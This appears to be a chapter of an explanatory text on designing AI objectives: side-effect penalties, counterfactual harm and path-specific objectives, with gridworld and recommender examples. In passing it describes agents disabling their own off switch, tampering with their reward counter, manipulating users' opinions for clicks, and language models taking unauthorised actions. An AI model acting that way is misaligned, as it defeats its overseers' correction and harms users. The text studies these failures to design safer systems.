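All these methods let the other agents react later to a changed action. That is appropriate for deciding what to do, but it can mislead about why a result was good or bad. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that suggests treatments for patients with sepsis and a clinician who can overrule it.

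Suppose the system suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and 40 per cent of such patients recover. If the system had suggested treatment E, the clinician would have distrusted the suggestion and used treatment F, and 70 per cent would have recovered. Suggesting E instead of C therefore raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. But E might be a terrible treatment, and suggesting it helps only because the clinician rejects it and uses F.

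To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three possible worlds. In the first, the system suggests E, and we note how the clinician responds. In the second, the system suggests C and everything follows as usual. In the third, the system suggests C, but the clinician acts as they would have after E. The *agent-specific effect* of the clinician is the difference in results between the third world and the second. In this example it is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points, so the whole benefit of suggesting E comes from changing what the clinician does.

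The comparison is harder when treatment continues for several days, because the clinician's response on Monday changes the patient's condition on Tuesday, which changes the system's next suggestion. Triantafyllou and colleagues first work out what the clinician would have done, letting both parties react to each other. They then measure the effect with the system's actual suggestions held fixed. Calculating this effect from records of past treatment generally requires further assumptions about how chance influences each step. In their simulations, much of an action's effect often passed through other agents.

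A hospital that wants patients to recover has reason to prefer the suggestion with the higher total effect, as long as the clinician keeps responding the same way. But if the hospital rewards the system for that effect, the system could learn to make alarming suggestions instead of good ones, and these would become dangerous once a more trusting clinician took over.

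## Objectives that penalise change or harm relative to a baseline

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined an agent that builds a paperclip in a box, where an antimatter bomb later destroys the clip. If the bomb will go off whether or not the agent builds anything, the agent can earn its reward for making the clip and still leave the world, after the explosion, almost exactly as it would have been anyway. The designers here want the agent to finish its task and otherwise change as little as possible, whereas difference rewards encouraged the drones to change things.

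The reason is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. If a robot's only objective is to cross a room quickly, it will walk through a vase that stands in its way. The designers could add a rule about vases, but they would need another for lamps and another for cats. Instead, they can penalise change in general:

**total reward = task reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)**

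The number λ sets how much task reward is needed to justify each unit of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Suppose breaking the vase saves time worth 1 point and moves the world 1 unit from the baseline, while making an omelette is worth 50 points and moves it 3 units. With λ = 10, breaking the vase scores 1 − 10 = −9 and making the omelette scores 50 − 30 = 20, so the agent walks around the vase and makes the omelette. With λ = 0.5 it also breaks the vase (1 − 0.5 = 0.5), and with λ = 20 it doesn't make the omelette (50 − 60 = −10).

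The baseline matters more here than it did for the drones. The drones' reward subtracted the same amount from every action, so almost any default gave the same ranking. When an objective penalises distance from the baseline, changing the baseline can reverse the agent's choice. For example, outcomes of 3 and 7 clips are 1 and 5 away from a baseline of 2, but 5 and 1 away from a baseline of 8.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

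Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break on the fifth of 20 time steps. The agent gets 50 points, once, for lifting it off. If the agent later puts it back, the vase breaks two steps later than it would have done. The designers could choose any of three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world when they switched the agent on, with the vase whole.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted, with the vase broken from the fifth step.
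- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Let λ be 2, and let the distance be 1 when the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. With the first two baselines, the agent pays at every step on which the states differ. With the third, it compares the futures that follow from acting and from waiting, and pays once for each action that changes the vase's fate. The totals are:

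| Baseline | Leave the vase | Rescue it | Rescue it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −32 | 50 | 22 |
| Inaction | 0 | 18 | 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 48 | 46 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back so that it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent loses 2 points a step for the rest of the episode if it keeps the vase whole. This behaviour is called *offsetting*. In Armstrong's box the designers want the agent's work undone, but most useful work is supposed to last. Under the same penalty, an agent that deflects an asteroid from a city would have a reason to make sure something else destroys the city.

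The starting-state baseline gives the right answer here only because somebody wants the vase rescued. Without the 50 points, leaving the vase still scores −32 and rescuing it scores 0, so the agent will pull the vase off the belt even if its owners are deliberately throwing it away. This tendency to obstruct changes made by other people or natural processes is called *clinginess*, or *interference*. Under the other two baselines, leaving the vase alone scores higher than rescuing it once the 50 points are removed.

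Stepwise inaction does best in this example, but it has its own difficulties. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what would follow from its action and from waiting, as the table assumes. Doing nothing can also be a terrible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing for a moment the car would crash, so spilling coffee over the seats adds nothing to the penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define "following the road" for every task. (This baseline can also give the agent a reason to work through other people, whose later choices become part of the background.)

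The inaction baseline also has the less obvious problem that a replacement may do the same job if the agent stays idle. If an expensive robot did nothing, its engineers would probably conclude that it was broken and install another one, just as the factory worker's employer would have hired someone else. Designers usually avoid this by using a fictional baseline in which the agent does nothing and nobody reacts to its failure.

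### How far the world has moved

The vase example measured distance by one fact, but a general penalty needs a measure that works without anyone choosing the facts. One candidate is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this *unreachability* measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more without increasing the penalty.

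Krakovna and colleagues count the possibilities that the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any plan can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states s:

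**distance = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)**

Suppose a crate blocks the agent's path, and 100 arrangements of the room are reachable from the baseline. Pushing the crate sideways leaves 90 of them reachable, while pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, leaves 40. If we ignore travel time, the distances are 0.1 and 0.6. If neither push can be exactly reversed, unreachability is 1 in both cases, so penalising it gives the agent no reason to prefer the sideways push.

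Counting states treats them all as equally important, although people care much more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback. That would help, but it would bring back some of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid, which is specifying what people value.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In *attainable utility preservation*, the designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it does not pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect from then on if it took action a in state s and afterwards pursued only that goal. The penalty is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing (∅):

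**R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, a clean floor and a supply of vases, and could earn 10 points on each if it did nothing. Spilling paint would reduce the points it could earn for the clean floor to 4. The change is 6 out of a total of 20, so with λ = 0.67 the robot loses about 0.2 points.

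The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designers want. Turner and colleagues argue that the same problems, such as broken equipment and blocked corridors, interfere with many different goals. If an agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Its designers can then correct a badly chosen reward before the damage is permanent.

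### Tests on small grids

Both groups tested their penalties in *gridworlds*, simple simulated rooms divided into squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Scores ranged from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With a starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it. In a version of the vase problem, an agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0 if the penalty discounted distant states, because the agent put the vase back. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both mistakes.

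The inaction baseline did not always cause offsetting. Relative reachability does not penalise reversible actions when it is undiscounted and counts only losses. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

Turner and colleagues used five rooms. In each, the agent could have a particular side effect: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a moving pallet. The auxiliary goals were random. The table records whether each method achieved the best available result:

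| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
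| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in whether the objective penalises the agent for becoming *more* able to achieve its auxiliary goals. Penalising gains gives an agent that expects its operators to switch it off a reason not to disable the switch. Once off, the agent can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch makes it far more able than doing nothing would. An agent penalised only for losses incurs no penalty for this. The drawback of penalising gains, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that the agent also has less reason to bring about changes that people would welcome.

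The off switch also shows why the simulated futures matter. The agent had two time steps in which to disable the switch. If it compared disabling the switch now with waiting a single step, it would assume that it could still disable the switch on the next step, and would find almost no difference. If staying on is worth 1 point a step and γ = 0.996, the penalty before scaling would be 1 under this comparison, but 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down.

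These experiments were proofs of concept in very small worlds. The agents that passed every test had perfect models of their surroundings and looked nine steps ahead. In its exact form, relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is infeasible outside a grid. Attainable utility needs only a set of goals, and Turner and colleagues found that five random ones were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate room. It is less clear that random goals would be informative in an office, where most random ways of scoring the positions of objects would be meaningless to people.

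λ also had to be chosen carefully. In most of the rooms, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and the net reward was 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67 the agent still gained 0.33 by finishing, but with λ above 1 it never finished.

### Penalties for newer systems

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the basic form of the penalty but changes how designers set its strength. The agent has five objectives in order of priority, rather than a fixed rate for trading impact against task reward: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The gaps between the weights are so large that no amount of success at the task can compensate for failing a higher-priority objective. The theory requires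 the task reward to have a known maximum, since otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty.

Nayebi also adapts attainable utility to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of each auxiliary measure. If an action would reduce the agent's confidence that its off switch works from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, the off-switch measure contributes a change of 0.3. The strict ranking makes the guarantees possible, but it removes the flexibility that let the agent break eggs for an omelette. If any auxiliary measure depends on whole eggs, the agent will put keeping them whole ahead of making the omelette.

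Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller language models, and adjust λ while the agent works:

**new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)**

Here the loss measures how badly the last action turned out, α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and an action with no loss lowers it by 0.01. If every action has one of these two losses, λ stays level on average when one action in ten has a loss of 1.

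Overman and Bayati tried this on text-based adventure games whose actions carry labels for ethical violations. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average score of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the score was 55.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the score fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 from always choosing the baseline. The method avoids having to guess λ, but somebody has to observe the losses. It also controls only the average loss, and if an agent's first serious mistake would be a catastrophe, there is no chance to raise λ afterwards.

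Side effects are still common in systems that people use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model took an action that the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong record or writing to the wrong person. This also happened in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 per cent on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4 per cent on the rest.

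This benchmark defines a side effect by what the user permitted rather than by distance from a baseline. That is probably the better definition for office work, where an email to the wrong client changes very little in the world but can do a lot of damage, and deleting 10,000 files may be exactly what the user asked for. But the definition helps only if somebody can work out what the user permitted, and the figure for ambiguous instructions suggests that current models have the most trouble with this.

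### Counting only changes for the worse

A penalty on all change does not distinguish between curing a patient and poisoning one. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) penalise only changes that leave somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so the survival rate is the same.

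| | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. An objective that counts survivors scores the two treatments equally.

The 10 per cent figure depends on the assumption that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it as patients who would not (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The figure would be zero if the treatment killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 20 per cent if it killed only patients who would have recovered. We can't tell from a clinical trial which of these is true, because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it.

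To define harm in general, let U be how good an outcome is for the person affected, and choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. Then

**harm = expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))**

where the expectation covers what would have happened to this person under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the same with the two terms reversed. On average, benefit minus harm equals the difference made. For treatment 1 that is 30 − 0 points, and for treatment 2 it is 40 − 10. A harm-averse agent maximises U − λ × harm. With λ = 1 and survival worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

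This is benefit minus harm, with harm weighted by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, harm counts double, as losses did for the paperclip agent that would not move its steel to the other side of town. That agent rejected a stochastically dominant option, and a harm-averse doctor can likewise reject a treatment that gives patients stochastically dominant prospects. The doctor has a better justification, because patients are separate people, and curing one does not compensate another for being killed. But before treatment, each patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving under either treatment, so a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

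Harm aversion also differs from an ordinary dislike of risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, cancel it and give her back $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. If the penalty is large enough to rule out the larger gamble, the assistant shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because the trade leaves Alice exposed to the market. A harm-averse assistant does not count losses Alice would have made anyway as harm, and it never lowers her expected return. It still isn't very cautious, because multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return by $1,900 and causes an expected harm of about $158. λ has to be about 12 before the assistant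 prefers the trade.

### What outcome data can't show

An objective that depends only on what actually happens can produce the same behaviour, for instance by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, but only as long as the treatments stay the same. Suppose the manufacturers change the drugs so that treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent, while treatment 2 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. Both treatments still save 80 per cent, but the extra penalty makes the agent avoid treatment 2, which is now the harmless one.

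Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. Call an objective *factual* if it assigns a score to each combination of context, action and actual outcome. Call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. The theorem states that for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that objective can select a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. It assumes that:

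- there is a default action and at least two others;
- for any two of these actions, the best outcome of either is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other, so the choice of action alone never settles which is better;
- no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

An agent that maximises U − λ × harm, with λ above zero, never chooses a strictly harmful action under any such change.

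The theorem shows that a bad change exists for every factual objective, but not how likely one is or how much harm would follow. Designers can also revise their objective when a drug changes. The harm-averse agent needs a causal model that specifies what would have happened to each patient, and Richens and colleagues assume that it has the right one. Outcome data alone cannot supply that model, so their result shifts the difficulty from choosing an objective to knowing the counterfactuals.

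Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this dependence explicit. They extend the idea to a series of decisions and penalise the *harm rate*, the proportion of people who do worse under an action than they would under a reference action. In their example, four patients each need treatment twice. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of 1/2, while surgery followed by medication gives 29 and 1/4. On one common model, the harm rate depends on ρ, the correlation between the same person's results under each treatment. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and results under each treatment have a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then harms 36 per cent of patients if ρ is 0, and 13 per cent if ρ is 0.9. The averages and spreads that a trial can measure are the same in both cases. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range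 of values for ρ, which is sensible, though such a wide range of harm rates could leave a hospital without a clear answer.

With a good model, an agent may be able to avoid a lot of harm by giving up a little average benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lower doses could halve the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2 per cent, or cut the harm by 90 per cent for a 2 per cent reduction. Nobody tested these predictions by giving patients the lower doses. The calculation also counted only worse symptoms than without the drug as harm, so it left out side effects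 such as restlessness.

### Harm compared with what?

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition of harm in 2022. They object to the way counterfactual harm relies on a default action, and to what it implies when something else would have caused the same damage.

The choice of default can affect who counts as harmed. Suppose a doctor withholds treatment 1 and half of the patients die. If the default is no treatment, the doctor has harmed nobody. If the default is treatment 1, the doctor has harmed the 30 per cent of patients whom it would have saved. A hospital can reasonably choose the second default, because its patients are entitled to standard care. Other cases involve no such entitlement. If a stranger considers giving you $1,000 but keeps it, it would be odd to say that the stranger harmed you, even though you would have been better off with the gift.

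Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead compare the person's situation with a default level of *utility*. Under the simplest form of their definition, as Richens and colleagues describe it, an action is harmful if it leaves the person below that level and acting otherwise would have left them better off. The stranger did no harm if your default is the money you already had. This matches ordinary judgement better, but somebody still has to set the level, and people who disagree about what a person is owed will disagree about where to set it.

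A default that changes over time causes further trouble. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of managing tuberculosis, with results ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

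If each patient's results under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment for 7 patients in 12, and weak antibiotics give a better result than strong ones for 7 in 12. But no treatment gives a better result than weak antibiotics for 25 in 36. A health service that always adopted whichever option harmed fewer people than it helped, compared with current practice, would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that it should compare expected utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle.

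The measure that Richens and colleagues use avoids the circle as long as the default stays fixed, since each option then has a single score. But if we treat the ranks as utilities, every switch in this case brings equal expected benefit and harm. Any extra weight on harm then counts against switching, so the health service would keep whichever option it happened to start with.

The other objection concerns *preemption*, in which one cause acts first and prevents a backup cause from operating. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase a second before a cat would have. The owner is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing, so the counterfactual harm is zero, even though the robot broke the vase. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a disagreement between a counterfactual account, on which a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and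 a causal account, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm. A causal account can hold fixed the fact that the cat never touched the vase. The vase would then have survived without the robot, so the robot caused the damage.

A penalty of zero is defensible as a guide to what the robot should do, because the vase would have been broken anyway. But an agent with this objective can cause, without penalty, any harm that it expects someone else to cause otherwise. The objective therefore has the same problem as the case of the two gunmen. If two robots each expect the other to break the vase, neither is penalised for breaking it.

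Richens and colleagues reply that a more detailed version of their measure, which tracks the path by which an action affects the outcome, can handle preemption. They also argue that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple models, so nobody could have used it to choose a dose of aripiprazole. Ease of computation is a good reason for an engineer to prefer a definition, but it doesn't show that the definition describes harm correctly.

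## Objectives that disregard some of the agent's own influence

A recommender system chooses which posts to show the users of a social network and earns a point for every click. Suppose it must show each user 100 posts a week for two weeks, either all about cooking or all about politics. A typical user at first clicks on 50 per cent of cooking posts and 40 per cent of political posts. But a week of political posts hardens the user's opinions, and from then on they click on 90 per cent of political posts. Cooking posts get 50 + 50 = 100 clicks and political posts get 40 + 90 = 130, so a recommender that maximises clicks will show political posts.

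Penalizing change or harm would be clumsy. A penalty on all change would count a new taste for baking against the recommender, and a penalty on harm would require the designers to decide which political opinions leave a user worse off. They can instead write the objective so that the recommender gets no reward for changing what people like. This reverses the difference-making criterion, by which causal decision theory holds the contents of box B fixed because the agent cannot influence them. Here the designers want the agent to choose as if it could not influence the user's opinions, even though it can.

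### Tracing the routes to a reward

To do this, the designers need to know how a choice can affect the reward. A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of those routes. It has a *decision node* for what the agent chooses, *utility nodes* for what the agent maximises, and *chance nodes* for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, except that an arrow into the decision node marks something the agent observes before it chooses. The recommender's diagram contains these routes:

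- posts → clicks
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- original opinions → later opinions → clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to control. Let X be a variable, such as the user's later opinions, and U the agent's utility. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d such that

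**E[U with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]**

On the left side, the agent's action is unchanged, and only X takes the value it would have had under d. For the recommender, the right side is 130 clicks. The left side is 40 + 40 = 80, the clicks it would get if it showed political posts but the user kept the opinions they would have had after a week of cooking posts. The two sides differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, and 50 of its 130 clicks depend on changing them.

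When the agent makes a single decision, there is a simple test that doesn't require any numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision, through X, to a utility node. If no arrows lead from the decision to X, then X is the same whatever the agent does. If no arrows lead from X to utility, changing X has no effect on utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal. (The two-week plan counts as one decision. For a longer series, an analyst can fix the agent's later policy and examine one choice at a time.)

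A path shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose the week of political posts raised the later click rate to just 50 per cent and left the user's interest in cooking unchanged. Politics would then earn 90 clicks and cooking 100. The recommender would choose cooking, and its clicks would be the same with either set of opinions, so there would be no incentive even though the path remained.

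The test also separates what an agent would like to control from what it can control. The recommender could earn more if it could choose the opinions that users arrive with, but no path leads from its decision to those opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but may have no way to bring that about.

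### Clicks from the user as they were

The designers can keep changes in the user's opinions from affecting the reward, even though they can't stop posts from causing those changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The reward now depends on the posts and the original opinions, so the recommender can't increase it by changing the user's opinions. Cooking still scores 100, but politics scores 40 + 40 = 80, so the recommender chooses cooking. It still looks for posts that the user would enjoy, because those increase the number of predicted clicks.

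The separate model must predict what the original user would click on. If it learns from people who have already spent a week reading political posts, its predictions will reflect their hardened opinions, and the recommender will again earn points for posts that appeal to hardened users. Carey and colleagues suggest learning from users who each saw only one post. That would keep the effect of earlier posts out of the data, but it would discard most of the data a social network has. The designers could learn little about a user's tastes from a single click, so they would probably have to estimate them from the clicks of similar people.

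### Ignoring effects along a chosen route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do damage by deliberately manipulating it. Political opinions are an example, since ranking them may be unethical even if it is possible. Share prices are another, because the law may forbid traders from moving them on purpose.

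A *path-specific objective* computes the value of an action as if it had no effect on the delicate part, Z. The designers choose a default action ā, and then

**score of a = E[U if the agent does a, with Z as it would have been under ā]**

All the other effects of a still count. A recommender can therefore raise its score by giving such good service that people visit more often, but the effect of its posts on their opinions does not affect its score. This differs from penalising changes to Z, because the agent has no reason either to keep opinions as they are or to change them.

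The default determines Z, so a different default can reverse the ranking of actions. If the default is a week of cooking posts, politics scores 80 and cooking 100. If the designers instead use the current recommender as the default, and it already shows political posts, Z is a set of hardened opinions. Politics then scores 40 + 90 = 130 and cooking still scores 100, so the new recommender also shows political posts.

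Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen to Z under a policy the designers trust. If that is too difficult, the designers can use a rule for how Z usually develops, or assume Z stays as it is now. The last option is the simplest, but it ignores changes that would have happened anyway. For example, someone about to have a baby will soon want different posts, whatever the recommender does.

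Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into a river. An agent that maximises its reward pushes the person. The designers treat the person's position as delicate and score each action as if the person were still on the path. The short way then appears blocked whether or not the agent pushes the person, so the agent goes the long way round.

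If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent updates the position and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness useful. They tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time and so occasionally pushed the person by mistake. With a penalty of 11 points for each push, it averaged 0.9, compared with 1 for an agent that made no such mistakes and −1 for the agent that pushed on purpose. However, the objective also removes any motive for pulling the person out, so the agent would walk past even if a rescue were easy, unless the designers gave it a separate reason to help.

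The same method could protect the program that counts the paperclip agent's clips. If the agent's reward is the number on the counter, rewriting the counter is easier than making clips. A penalty for tampering may not help, because an agent that can rewrite the counter may be able to delete the penalty too. The designers can instead have the agent evaluate each possible future with the current counting program, so that a future with a corrupted counter and no clips scores zero. The method is probably better suited to this than to protecting opinions, because an agent with no reason to rewrite a program is unlikely to do so by chance.

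### Influence without a motive

A recommender can easily change users' opinions by accident. Suppose the typical user already clicks on 60 per cent of political posts. Measured against the original opinions, politics scores 60 + 60 = 120 and cooking scores 100, so the recommender shows politics and the user's opinions harden exactly as they did before. The new objective no longer rewards the recommender for hardening opinions, but political posts score higher even without that reward.

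The term *instrumental control incentive* therefore covers only influence that serves as a means to a reward, not side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes these incentives from intentions. An intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over a variable. The same path test applies to both, so without a path, the agent can't be changing opinions intentionally in this sense. This may matter for deciding whether the designers built a manipulative system, but the system can still harden a user's opinions as a side effect.

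A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but doesn't break when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face many attempts to influence them in different directions. That may be true of one article or advertisement, but it seems less likely of a system that chooses most of what somebody reads every day. Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability is hard to prove.

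Their main experiment used a simulation, built by other researchers, in which small neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users visit more often when they get recommendations they like, and become more interested in whatever they see. After training, users' preferences had drifted less from their starting point with path-specific objectives than with the ordinary objective. The three ways of setting the reference gave similar results, although the simulated policy did slightly better than the two shortcuts. Compared with the ordinary objective, the recommendations were about as accurate and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

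But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of anything they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they keep showing people the same topics. The experiment supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces manipulation with little downside, but a few equations modeled the users, and their tastes changed in the way the simulation's builders had assumed. We can't infer from it how much of the drift on a real social network comes from the incentive and how much would occur without it.

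### Two changes that always happen together

To compute a path-specific score, the agent has to predict the behaviour of a hypothetical person. For example, a social network can observe users who read a week of political posts and users who read a week of cooking posts, but not a user who read the political posts and has the opinions they would have had after the cooking posts. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects over a single step, no experiment can determine these scores without further assumptions. A simulator can compute these scores because its builders wrote the equations.

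Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman showed in 2021 how this can defeat the purpose of the objective. Their own example involves players of a mobile game, but the problem also arises for the recommender. Suppose a week of political posts makes users fonder of politics and also teaches them about it. The designers treat fondness as delicate and are happy for the recommender to increase knowledge. In the data, everyone who saw the posts gained both and everyone else gained neither. The recommender now has to predict how often a user with the new knowledge and the old fondness would click on political posts in the second week:

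| What the model takes to cause the extra clicks | Score for politics | Score for cooking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fondness | 40 + 40 = 80 | 100 | Cooking |
| Knowledge | 40 + 90 = 130 | 100 | Politics |

Both models fit the data perfectly. With the second model, the recommender behaves just as it did when its designers rewarded it for real clicks. A larger dataset might include a few people who learned a lot about politics without coming to like it more. But those people are likely to be unusual in other ways, and the recommender would then base its treatment of everyone on them.

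Researchers who had developed the diagrams agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They had originally used the term "control incentive" and added "instrumental" to make clear that side effects do not count. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating opinions on purpose. I think he was right, because the designers introduced the new objective to change the recommender's choice, and if knowledge is a proxy for fondness, the choice stays the same.

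Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, replied that the designers can add knowledge to the diagram and hold it fixed as well. Politics then scores 80 on either model. This works if the designers can identify every such stand-in, but a recommender that gets no credit for teaching people things has less incentive to show them anything informative. Holtman acknowledged that blocking more and more routes would weaken the agent's ability to earn clicks. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice when one variable can act as a proxy for another.

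Even without proxies, the method depends on the designers having drawn the right diagram. Suppose political posts also harden the opinions of the user's friends, who then send the user more links to click on. If the designers left the friends out, they may think they have closed every route through people's opinions when one is still open. They can't always avoid the problem by watching what the system does, because some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The path test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so one worth a single click a year looks the same on the diagram as one worth a million.

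### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answers

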